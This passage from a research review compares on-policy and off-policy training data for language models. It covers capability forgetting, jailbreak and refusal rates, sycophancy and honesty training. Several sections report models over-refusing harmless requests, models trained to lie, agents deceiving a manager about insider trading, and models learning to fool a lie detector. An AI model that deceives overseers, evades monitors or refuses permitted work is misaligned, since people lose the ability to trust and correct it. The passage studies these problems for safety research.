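| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

The same off-model answers could do severe damage or almost none, depending on how developers trained the model and not only on how broad its pretraining was. This is the best evidence that fine-tuning can leave a good model mostly intact. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, training a model on its own earlier answers, but the model did not learn the task well. Smaller batches may explain the different result, because they allow more updates in each pass through the data.

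With well-chosen settings, SFT roughly matched self-distillation on chemistry and tool use for Qwen2.5-7B. On US bar exam questions, however, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on other tasks, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. When Joshi and colleagues limited the average loss to 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 and self-distillation gained 18.5. On-policy training still seems to have an advantage when the model has more to learn, and it worked across a wider range of learning rates.

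At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that required a written response and by 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. This matches the pattern after chat training, where MMLU scores held up but long mathematical reasoning got worse. The chat experiments are worth repeating with smaller updates to see how much of the damage remains.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that smaller learning rates greatly reduced the damage from specialised training without much loss on the target task. None of the methods they tested, including smaller learning rates, removed the damage in every case.

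### Forgetting in released models

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the problem if developers already avoid the worst settings. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models, mostly publicly released, before and after a stage of training. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the stage and wrongly after it, because averages can hide such losses. For example, accuracy on four-option questions could stay at 60% while 10% of the questions change from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. Lucky guesses would account for about 5 of the 10 percentage points lost, and the method subtracts them.

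Forgetting was mostly low to moderate (moderate means 10% to 20% of questions), far below what experiments on continual learning had suggested. Larger models usually forgot less. SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning data had similar effects. The models tested included several that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's text, so large amounts of off-model data don't always cause severe forgetting. But those models started as base models and had no trained reasoning style of their own to lose.

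The exceptions fit the other evidence. Models trained narrowly on code forgot a lot, partly because they stopped following instructions about answer format, with some putting their answers inside Python code. Knowledge of culture also declined more than knowledge of most other subjects. Released models probably show less forgetting than models from a typical training run, because developers tend to release only the versions that do well in their own tests.

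### What carries over to preference pairs

Shenfeld and colleagues ran the most direct test, using their chemistry task and SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model. The preferred responses were correct answers from GPT-4o, and the dispreferred ones were incorrect answers from an external model. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. A version of REINFORCE that trained only on the model's own correct answers caused as little forgetting as GRPO, so learning from wrong answers doesn't explain why GRPO preserves existing abilities. The SimPO pairs were both written by other models and fixed throughout training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two properties. DPO's reference model might also have reduced the forgetting.

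Geng and colleagues' results are more favourable. SFT on weaker models' answers made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worse, but DPO on pairs of those answers did not. This would make sense if an unfamiliar reasoning style causes most of the harm, because DPO should do little to move the model towards a style that both responses in a pair share. Training the student to prefer another model's answer to its own would teach the difference in style directly, and might do as much damage as SFT. The SimPO result would fit this account only if the correct and incorrect answers also differed in style.

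Developers usually run DPO at a much lower learning rate than SFT, which should also help, but Joshi and colleagues left open how the learning rate affects forgetting. A good test would be to train one student on both kinds of pair at several learning rates, then measure its performance on long math problems.

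## Refusals, jailbreaks and sycophancy

Mathematics scores can show whether tuning has damaged a model's reasoning, but not whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Data that leave general ability intact might therefore make a model less safe. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, looked for this effect by comparing preference pairs from several sources.

### Similar general scores, different attack rates

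They took six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. After SFT on a mixture of general and safety data, they ran three passes of DPO on pairs for 10,000 prompts. They built the pairs in seven ways. In four of them, a reward model or a person had compared the responses:

- The model wrote all the responses, and a reward model picked the best and the worst.
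- Six models of similar size, including the one in training, wrote the responses, and the reward model picked.
- Eleven models wrote the responses, including GPT-4o and four larger open models, and the reward model picked.
- Both responses came from the original dataset, where people had compared them.

In the other three, each response's label depended only on its source. The preferred response always came from GPT-4o, a larger open model or the dataset's preferred responses, and the dispreferred response always came from the model being trained.

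With prompts from UltraFeedback, the choice of method barely affected general ability. For each model, the methods' average scores on five tests of knowledge and common sense were within 2 percentage points of each other.

The researchers built the safety pairs from SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related prompts. GPT-4o then rated the harmfulness of each model's answers to 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark from 1 to 5. The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of answers with the most harmful rating.

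| Source of the pairs | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |
| Pool of 11 models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
| Original dataset | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
| Pool of 6 models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
| GPT-4o preferred to the model | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
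| Larger model preferred to the model | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
| Dataset's preferred response preferred to the model | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |

Pairs from the model itself gave the lowest rate for all six models, and the three methods that always marked the model's own response as worse gave the highest. Prompts from another safety dataset, HH-RLHF, gave similar results.

The general scores and the attack rates came from separate training runs on different prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that any single dataset harmed safety while leaving general ability intact. The averages also hide some changes in ability. Mistral v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU after training on the GPT-4o pairs and 47% after training on the original pairs, but a gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, offset the lower score in the average. The five tests are mostly multiple-choice,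 so they could have missed damage to long written reasoning.

### Learning to recognise the writer

Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned style instead of safety. When GPT-4o writes every preferred response and the model writes every dispreferred one, the two sets differ consistently in wording, tone and structure. A simple linear classifier could tell them apart with almost no overlap in its scores. DPO can therefore lower its loss by making everything typical of GPT-4o more likely, whether or not it relates to safety.

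This can happen quickly because small changes add up over a long response. Suppose both responses have 200 tokens, and training makes each of GPT-4o's tokens 13% more likely and each of the model's own tokens 12% less likely. The gap between the two log-probabilities then grows by about 50 nats. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.007, and the weight on that pair's gradient falls to about 1% of its initial value, so the model learns almost nothing more about safety from the pair. In the experiment, the loss on the GPT-4o pairs dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, while the loss on the model's own pairs declined slowly.

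Attack rates were lowest, though, for pairs that the classifier found moderately hard to separate. They were higher for the hardest pairs, perhaps because the two responses in those pairs differed too little in safety.

The researchers couldn't identify the style feature responsible either. They started from a model with an attack rate of 51%. Matching the average lengths of preferred and dispreferred responses gave 49%, removing formatting artefacts gave 60%, and matching the responses' relevance to the prompt gave 53%. With only 100 test requests, none of these differences is clearly distinguishable from chance.

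### Testing the explanation

Two of the seven methods use the dataset's preferred responses. The average attack rate was 26% when these were paired with the dataset's own dispreferred responses, but 57% when they were paired with the model's responses. Off-policy preferred responses therefore can't explain the failure by themselves. The gap is what one would expect if the model learns whatever distinguishes preferred from dispreferred responses, since only the second method pairs another writer's responses with the model's own.

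But the labels may also have been worse. In the three methods with the highest attack rates, nobody checked whether the preferred response was safer. The models had already gone through some safety training, so their own responses probably included refusals. A pair that marks a refusal as worse than a harmful answer directly trains the model to comply with harmful requests. One could test this explanation by keeping only the pairs where a reward model agrees with the label. Wang and colleagues describe a variant that uses a reward model this way, but their full table of attack rates doesn't include it.

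The fairest comparison is among the three methods that share a reward model. Their average rates were 14% with the model's own responses, 22% with the pool of 11 and 28% with the pool of six. The larger pool included stronger writers, so the model's own responses probably did not lead because they were better written. However, for some models the lead was only two or three requests out of 100. A cruder measure, which looks for standard refusal phrases, reverses the order, averaging 54% for the model's own pairs and 36% for the pool of 11. It misses refusals that are worded differently, so GPT-4o's ratings are probably more accurate. By both measures, the methods that always marked the model's response as worse did worst on average.

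The test was also narrow. The published example is an undisguised harmful request, so these "attack" rates seem to measure ordinary refusal. Wang and colleagues do not report testing whether the safer models also refused harmless requests.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison, training a small language model on refusals written either by people or by the model itself. In both cases, the refusal was the preferred response and the model's ordinary answer was the dispreferred one. The human-written refusals had high perplexity under the model, and training on them caused too many refusals and severe forgetting. The model wrote its own refusals under a system prompt telling it to refuse, and these taught it to decline unsafe requests without the same side effects. They were still off-policy, because the model wrote them under a different prompt. The excessive refusals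 from human-written text are the opposite of the failure in *More is Less*. This suggests that unfamiliar preferred text doesn't always shift safety behavior in the same direction.

Training a model on pairs in which it wrote both responses doesn't always work. Razin and colleagues' models refused less after DPO on their own pairs, most of which consisted of two refusals. Wang and colleagues' models may have produced more pairs with one safe and one harmful answer. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, reports that neither off-policy nor on-policy pairs stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. After DPO on the on-policy pairs, the model ranked the training pairs almost perfectly, but the answers it generated didn't change.

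### Why refusals may be easy to lose

Refusals tend to be much more uniform than other answers. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave two chat models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of answers to harmless instructions but in over 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began with the same words.

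The researchers then trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed unrelated sentence, or a safe response written for each request. It learned both fixed sentences within about 100 steps, so learning the refusal looked much like memorising an arbitrary string. In a separate measurement at the start of training, the gradient for the fixed refusal was eight times as large as for the tailored responses. Learning a standard refusal requires a large change to the model, but the refusal has little to do with what the request means, which may make it easy for later training to overwrite the refusal.

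Safety training on tailored responses held up somewhat better, but further training still undid much of it. In one test with Mistral-7B, the share of harmful answers was 10.5% after safety training on tailored responses and 18.3% after training on the dataset's original ones. Further training on harmless data raised these figures to 70.1% and 73.2%.

By this account, text that a model wrote itself can still be a poor training target, because the model's own refusals may be as formulaic as anyone else's. Perplexity alone can't show whether a response is a good target, since it doesn't measure whether the response addresses the request.

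### Training a model to ignore pressure

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, for example by presenting the request as fiction. In both cases, the model often behaves well until someone adds something to the prompt. A developer can therefore use the model's answer to the original prompt as the training target for the altered prompt.

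*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested this with SFT on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote its own targets once, before training. For sycophancy, the paper compared these targets with older ones written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The older targets gave worse results on both sycophancy and MMLU for every model, except that the smallest tied on sycophancy. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also a weaker model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar text from that of poorer answers.

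They also tried DPO, training each model to prefer its answer to the original prompt over its answer to the altered one. This was extremely effective against sycophancy in the smallest model but was the least effective method on Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though each model had written both responses.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed targets with on-policy distillation. The model answers the altered prompt, and the teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model that sees only the original prompt. If a user insists the answer is C and the model starts to argue for C, the frozen copy will usually give those tokens a lower probability.

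The sycophancy test used MMLU questions with an added user preference for a wrong option. On average, three models chose the suggested option 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after SFT on fixed targets and 8.1% after on-policy training. Some of these answers were ordinary mistakes. Subtracting how often the models chose the same wrong option without the suggestion leaves 9.7%, 5.5% and 2.4%, which makes the relative advantage of on-policy training larger.

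Both methods stopped nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreak attacks, so that test hardly distinguished them. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model and allowed it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, followed by scores on MATH-500.

| Model | Attack success: untrained, SFT, on-policy | MATH-500: untrained, SFT, on-policy |
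|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95, 16.9, 0.0 | 89.2, 87.6, 88.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100, 12.0, 1.2 | 80.8, 57.4, 59.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94, 0.0, 0.0 | 90.6, 6.8, 88.4 |

The paper's abstract gives defence rates of nearly 99% for on-policy training and 87% for SFT, but the table's figures average 99.6% and 90.4%. The perfect defence rate of gpt-oss-20b after SFT is misleading. SFT cut the model's GPQA score from 62.6% to 3.5%, so the model may have resisted attacks partly because it had lost most of its ability to answer questions.

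SFT against sycophancy did less damage but still lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three ability tests by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training lowered them by at most about 7. The abstract cites a 28-point loss on MATH-500 as an example of the damage from SFT. But on-policy training didn't always protect ability. Qwen3-8B lost about 22 points on MATH-500 after jailbreak training with either method.

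In the jailbreak experiments, SFT used a learning rate ten times that of on-policy training and made five to nine passes over 100 prompts, each with a single fixed answer. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that a lower learning rate could have prevented much of the damage, so this comparison probably exaggerates how much training on fixed answers reduces a model's abilities.

### The ability cost of safety training

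Safety training often makes a model less capable, a loss researchers call the safety tax. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the tax remained even when models were trained on safe answers they had written themselves, which suggests that unfamiliar text is not its only cause.

They compared three methods on five reasoning models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from the same dataset. SafeChain is SFT on answers by a 70-billion-parameter model. ThinkSafe is SFT on each model's own safe answers, written under an instruction to refuse. Their own method, OPSA, is on-policy distillation with a frozen copy of the model as the teacher. The teacher's prompt includes an instruction to refuse harmful requests or, for harmless ones, to be helpful. The table averages their results over the five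 models.

| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9 |

Training the model on its own fixed answers made it much safer than training it on the larger model's answers, but preserved only slightly more of its reasoning ability. OPSA preserved nearly all of that ability.

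Fu and colleagues explain this by where in the response the decision to refuse occurs. On 500 harmful prompts, they compared the next-token probabilities of a small model with those of its safety-prompted copy. The probabilities differed most in the first 10 tokens, especially on words that begin a compliant answer, and much less after about 30. SFT weights every token equally in its loss, so the first 10 tokens of a 500-token answer make up only 2% of the terms. The rest train the model to reproduce wording and reasoning that may have little to do with the decision. Counting terms somewhat overstates the problem, because tokens that already have high probability produce small updates. OPSA also scores every token, but its updates are small wherever the model's probabilities are already close to those of its prompted copy.

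The comparison with ThinkSafe doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy sampling, because OPSA also replaces single target tokens with the copy's full set of probabilities. Fu and colleagues chose the copy's instruction partly by its effect on HarmBench, one of their test benchmarks, so the safety result may be inflated.

A later comparison casts doubt on the benefit for reasoning. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ThinkSafe and OPSA on three models. OPSA was safer on all three, but it scored slightly lower on reasoning than ThinkSafe on two of them and refused more harmless requests on every model.

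Liu and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this kind of training. Once the model has written a long unsafe passage, the prompted copy becomes much less able to steer the answer back to safety, so its scores for later tokens are unreliable. The safety instruction also changes the copy's style. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the disagreement between the model and the copy, and more than half of the disagreement on those tokens was unrelated to safety. A model can therefore learn irrelevant features of style even with on-policy sampling, which resembles the mechanism proposed for mixed preference pairs.

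Their method, EOPSA, limits the length of responses and trains only on tokens where the model and the copy differ about safety, such as where a response turns from complying with the request to questioning it. For Qwen3-1.7B, this left about 7 tokens per example. The model's defence rate rose from 54.4% to 91.2%, compared with 88.7% after OPSA. Its average reasoning score fell from 62.8 to 61.7, compared with 59.9 after OPSA. In another test, training only on tokens where the response begins to examine the request's risks raised the defence rate to 89.3%, using an average of less than one token per example.

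The choice of which tokens to train on may therefore matter as much as whether the model generated them. One test would be to run SFT on a fixed set of the model's own answers, with the loss restricted to the same safety-related tokens. If the model kept its reasoning ability, on-policy sampling would be less important than it appears.

The gap is larger when safety training uses another model's text. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), Wu, Fang and colleagues replace the frozen copy with a slowly updated one that has a written safety policy in its prompt, and compare this method with SFT on a stronger model's safe answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SFT lowered the MATH-500 score from 53.4% to 40.4%, while the score after on-policy self-distillation was 54.2%. Before training, the model fully answered 94.4% of harmless requests that look dangerous, compared with 81.6% after SFT and 88.8% after self-distillation.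 Average attack success was similar, at 8.0% for SFT and 7.0% for self-distillation. For the other two models, SFT was slightly better on one of the two jailbreak tests. The main advantage of self-distillation here was that it preserved more ability and caused fewer unnecessary refusals.

### Rare failures and persistent attackers

Rare failures also matter more for safety than for general ability. If a model gets an extra 1% of science questions wrong, its score falls by one point. But an attack with a 1% chance of success has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. An attacker can also look for prompts that make a harmful response more likely.

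Averages can therefore hide most of a safety problem. Fu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with a set of jailbreak templates written by people. On average, 1.4% of attempts succeeded after ThinkSafe and 0.7% after OPSA, a difference of less than one percentage point. But at least one template worked for 90.6% of the harmful requests after ThinkSafe and for 61.6% after OPSA. OPSA was considerably safer by this second measure, though both models were still easy to break.

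OPSA's advantage over ThinkSafe was clearest against attacks that supply the beginning of a compliant answer. These attacks succeeded less often against OPSA on all five models. This fits the finding that whether a model refuses depends mostly on the first few tokens of its answer. Against an attacker that revises its prompt after each reply, OPSA did better than ThinkSafe on two models and worse on three.

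On-policy sampling updates the responses a model trains on but not the prompts, so training may never include the kind of prompt the model fails on. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) addresses this by training an attacker model and a defender model against each other. The defender resisted strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models. Training was significantly more stable with off-policy samples included than with only on-policy ones.

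## Honesty, and behaviour the model rarely produces

On-policy training can only correct what a model does when sampled. The models that Han and colleagues trained against sycophancy gave in to users' wrong suggestions often enough for this to work. Rarer faults are harder to catch. For example, a chat model might lie about its own conduct only when it has a secret goal and orders to protect it, and almost never in the ordinary conversations used for training.

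Suppose a model answers dishonestly once in 1,000 attempts. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a group of eight honest answers provides no training signal about honesty, and over 99% of groups of eight would be entirely honest. SFT on the model's own honest answers also does little, because its gradient is largest on unlikely tokens. If the model already gives the honest answer with probability 0.99, the gradient is about a hundredth of what it would be for an answer the model never gives.

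Good behaviour can also be missing from a model's samples. The film quote was missing from the samples of one of Clay and colleagues' models until SFT supplied it. According to *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a general strength of off-policy data is that it can expose a model to behaviour it would not yet reliably produce.

However, the argument depends on whether developers know a prompt that provokes the fault. If they do, they can sample the fault on-policy, as Han and colleagues did by adding pressure to the user's question. Off-policy examples matter most when nobody knows such a prompt.

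### Training a model to confess

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used a method they call self-report fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes. The method is SFT on short conversations in which the user asks a school-level question, the model answers, and the user asks whether the answer was true. Each of 385 questions appeared twice, once with a correct answer that the model then confirmed and once with a false answer that it then admitted was false. The training covered both of the model's turns, so GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers as well as to admit them.

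The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal. In one, it had to book flights for a group while favouring an expensive airline. The system prompt included an instruction to keep the goal confidential. When asked afterwards, the untrained model never admitted to a secret goal. The trained model's admissions had an F1 score of 0.98, meaning it admitted nearly every secret goal and rarely confessed to one it didn't have. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The training data had never mentioned secret goals. The trained model still pursued secret goals as often as before, so the training changed only what it reported.

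Training on the false first answers was essential. When Li and colleagues trained only on the admissions and supplied the false answers as existing text, detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and the model revealed no details on any of them. Before training, GPT-4.1 already judged such answers correctly 99% of the time, so training on the admissions alone had almost nothing to correct. Training only on the false first answers cut this accuracy to 72% (guessing would give 50%). Li and colleagues suggest that learning to give false answers makes the model less truthful about them, and that training on admissions therefore has a larger effect.

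They call these mistakes "on-policy" because the model learns to produce them. But before training, GPT-4.1 would not have given these answers to the same questions, so they are off-policy by the usual definition. GPT-4.1 wrote the mistakes itself when asked for incorrect answers, so they are not off-model.

The method has drawbacks. The trained model gave false answers to 39% of new questions of the same kind. When a system prompt conflicted with a user's instruction, it followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%.

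### Supplied mistakes and the model's own

In *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on-policy* (2026), Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid the false answers by using mistakes that GPT-4.1 already makes. They sampled ten answers to every question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and kept the questions that the model got right 40% to 80% of the time. The false answer in the off-policy training data was an option the model had never chosen, while in the on-policy data it was one of the model's own wrong answers. The questions, format and training settings were the same.

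The first test used 100 new questions. The researchers inserted a right or wrong answer as if the model had given it, then asked the model whether the answer was true. The discrimination score is the percentage of wrong answers the model called false minus the percentage of right answers it called false, so a model that calls every answer false scores zero. Without a system prompt, every model reliably admitted its wrong answers, including the untrained one. When a system prompt told the models to defend the answer, the trained models still admitted wrong answers, but the untrained model did not. When the prompt told them to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake, the off-policy model scored 48 and the on-policy model scored 5, about the same as the untrained model.

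In the second test, the model acted as a tutor with a secret goal, either to get the user's email address or to steer the user to a link. The off-policy version had a nearly perfect F1 score when asked directly, and it was the only version that reliably revealed the goal when asked open-ended questions. A version trained on all ten sampled answers, right and wrong, did much worse.

The on-policy version preserved factual accuracy much better. On short factual questions from SimpleQA that the untrained model could answer, the off-policy version was wrong 48% of the time and the on-policy version 11%. The model from *Spilling the Beans* was wrong 43% of the time. Chaurasia and colleagues give two error rates for the untrained model, "essentially 0%" in their summary and 9% in their results. The first may simply reflect the choice of questions, and the second may come from asking them again.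 On-policy training added about 11 percentage points of error and off-policy training about 48 if the baseline is 0%, or 2 and 39 if it is 9%.

Both the benefit and the cost fit the argument about rare behaviour. If GPT-4.1 gets a question right 60% of the time, training it on one right and one wrong answer of its own hardly changes how it answers, while training it on an answer it never gives changes it far more. This damage differs from the loss of mathematical reasoning in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* because the errors here were deliberately included in the training data.

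A model that gets half its facts wrong is useless as an assistant, but it could still work as an auditor. Li and colleagues left the assistant unchanged and had the trained copy answer questions about the assistant's transcripts. The copy detected secret goals slightly less well, recovered fewer details, and became vulnerable to decoys, innocent goals that the system prompt offered as a cover story. It still did far better than the untrained model.

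### Two explanations that failed

A model may believe its own wrong answers, in which case training it to say "that was false" teaches it to contradict what it believes. *Spilling the Beans* offers some support for this. Li and colleagues took very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Training it to report which answers were actually true mostly eliminated the transfer to secret goals. Much of that transfer returned when they trained it to report what it believed, even though it was wrong.

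Chaurasia and colleagues tested this by building two on-policy datasets of equal difficulty. They measured belief in an answer as the share of samples in which the model gave it. The wrong answers had an average belief of 0.13 in one dataset and 0.65 in the other. Both datasets led to nearly the same detection of secret goals, far below that of the off-policy version, so the strength of belief doesn't seem to explain the gap.

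The test had a small sample, and GPT-4.1 may also not have known that the answers in the weak-belief set were wrong. If a wrong answer has a belief of 0.65, the right one can have at most 0.35, so the questions with such answers were apparently harder than those in the main comparison. The two datasets were equally difficult, so GPT-4.1 must usually have missed the questions in the weak-belief set too. Chaurasia and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate belief from source, because an answer from outside has a belief of about zero by construction.

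Their other hypothesis was that on-policy training creates a narrow reflex, in which the model disowns its own answers but not other people's. They showed the on-policy and off-policy versions wrong answers that GPT-4.1 gives and wrong answers that it never gives. Both versions disowned 89% of the answers that GPT-4.1 never gives. Of the answers that it does give, the on-policy version disowned 47% and the off-policy version 27%. The on-policy version disowned its own answers more often, but it was just as good as the off-policy version at disowning others, so a narrow reflex can't explain its failure elsewhere.

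Chaurasia and colleagues now hypothesise that the model is transferring a habit of reporting in line with its beliefs. This would explain why the off-policy version stands by more of its own wrong answers, but it fits less well with the first test, where training on weakly held answers should have helped.

The off-policy version may also have become less obedient to system prompts. In both tests, the instruction to conceal was in the system prompt, and without one even untrained GPT-4.1 reliably admits mistakes. A model could therefore get a good discrimination score just by ignoring the prompt. Li and colleagues traced their own model's loss of obedience to the false first answers, and thought this loss had probably contributed to the confessions but was not the main cause. Off-policy false answers could plausibly weaken obedience more than the model's own mistakes do. Measuring how well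 both versions follow harmless system prompts would help settle this.

All of these results come from GPT-4.1, mostly with a single random seed, and outsiders can't inspect its internal representations. The gap in discrimination is large, but it needs to be replicated in other models before developers can treat it as a rule about honesty training.

### Other evidence on honesty training

*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, a 2026 post, describes fine-tuning models on answers with either true or false labels and testing them on unrelated subjects, including Chinese state censorship. Training changed the models' behaviour in the same way whether the labels were true or false. An honesty experiment therefore needs a control group trained on dishonest labels, to check whether the honest labels caused the change. The experiment with very hard questions in *Spilling the Beans*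 partly provides such a control, and in that experiment the labels did affect behaviour.

In another comparison, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of truthful and deceptive answers (*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*). A simulated careless rater usually preferred the lie. If a detector that reads the model's internal activations flagged an answer, a careful rater judged it instead. The researchers used the resulting labels to train a reward model for on-policy reinforcement learning.

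The researchers compared labelled pairs from people and other models (off-policy) with pairs from the model being trained, which they prompted to produce both truths and lies. With Llama models of 8 billion parameters, off-policy pairs led to more honest models, whichever data the detector was trained on. At 70 billion parameters, the differences were mostly within the noise. A detector trained on other writers' text wrongly flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers at its most sensitive settings. Every run ended with on-policy reinforcement learning, so the experiment compares only sources of labelled pairs.

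On-policy sampling can also do harm when the reward is flawed. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, asked whether training with a lie detector makes models honest or teaches them to fool it. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary of the work, lists off-policy training methods, a detector that catches most lies and a strong KL penalty among the conditions that reduce deception. On-policy training probably does worse because a model that keeps sampling has more chances to find lies the detector misses, and the reward then makes those lies common.

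Detectors trained on a model's own lies don't necessarily generalize either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that such detectors barely beat ordinary prompted models on unfamiliar cases. They used only on-policy lies, so the result doesn't show that lies from other sources would have worked better.

### Deception by agents

The best recent evidence for on-policy honesty training comes from *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven open models as agents in a simulated trading firm, either alone or in teams of three. The models received inside information about a merger, decided whether to trade, reported their reasons and then answered a manager's direct question. The main measure is the share of all runs in which a model traded on the information and kept lying about it to the end.

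The researchers first ran SFT on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading. They then used on-policy distillation, with a small model that had the same honesty training as the teacher.

| Setting | Untrained | After SFT | After SFT and on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents | 31% | 16% | 6% |
| Teams | 62% | 30% | 15% |

Training on the fixed honesty examples therefore also reduced deception on an unfamiliar task, and on-policy training roughly halved the deception that remained. In teams, most of the first drop came from models trading on inside information less often, in 37% of runs instead of 68%. Among teams that did trade on it, the share that kept lying fell only from about 91% to 81%.

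Averaged over the conditions, on-policy distillation reduced persistent deception for all seven models, both alone and in teams. But in one condition, where Llama-3.1-8B worked in a team whose members acted in sequence and faced a high risk of detection, persistent deception rose from 12% after SFT to 14% after distillation.

The experiment doesn't isolate the value of on-policy sampling, because the distilled models also trained for longer and on additional prompts. The teacher may also have learned more from the honesty data, because its training updated all of its weights, while the students' training updated only a small set of added weights. A fairer comparison would give the SFT models the same extra prompts with answers written by the teacher.

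Fixed data don't always help agents this much. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a deception rate of 21% before honesty training, 18% after SFT and 17% after DPO. The uncertainty intervals for these changes run from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of more than 10, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the training worked.

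Onyame and colleagues train on off-policy examples first, then on-policy. This order makes sense if the model is rarely honest under pressure, because the off-policy examples make honesty common enough to sample, and on-policy training then strengthens it in the model's own responses. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* found the same order best for Zephyr but not for Llama-3.

### Whether pretraining supplies the right behaviour

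If pretraining had already made honest and cooperative conduct likely, developers would have less need for examples from other sources. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how much this depends on the text about AI in a model's training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and varied only that text. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

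Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving evaluators to protect the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning.

| Text about AI | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
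|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Broad pretraining alone did not produce the right behaviour. The model trained on ordinary web text did only slightly better than a coin toss, and removing text made it safer. But a small amount of relevant text had a large effect, and adding it only in the last 1% of training kept most of the benefit.

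The effect also persisted after SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model trained on text about good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about good behaviour scored about 4 points lower on average across seven ability tests.

These questions measure which of two actions a model chooses when shown both. They don't measure how often the model would produce the good action without being shown it, which determines whether on-policy training can reward that action. Tice and colleagues also didn't test agents or use reinforcement learning.

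### When reinforcement learning follows

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) did both. The researchers started with an ordinarily pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about good behaviour, a second on the same number of tokens from the documents about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

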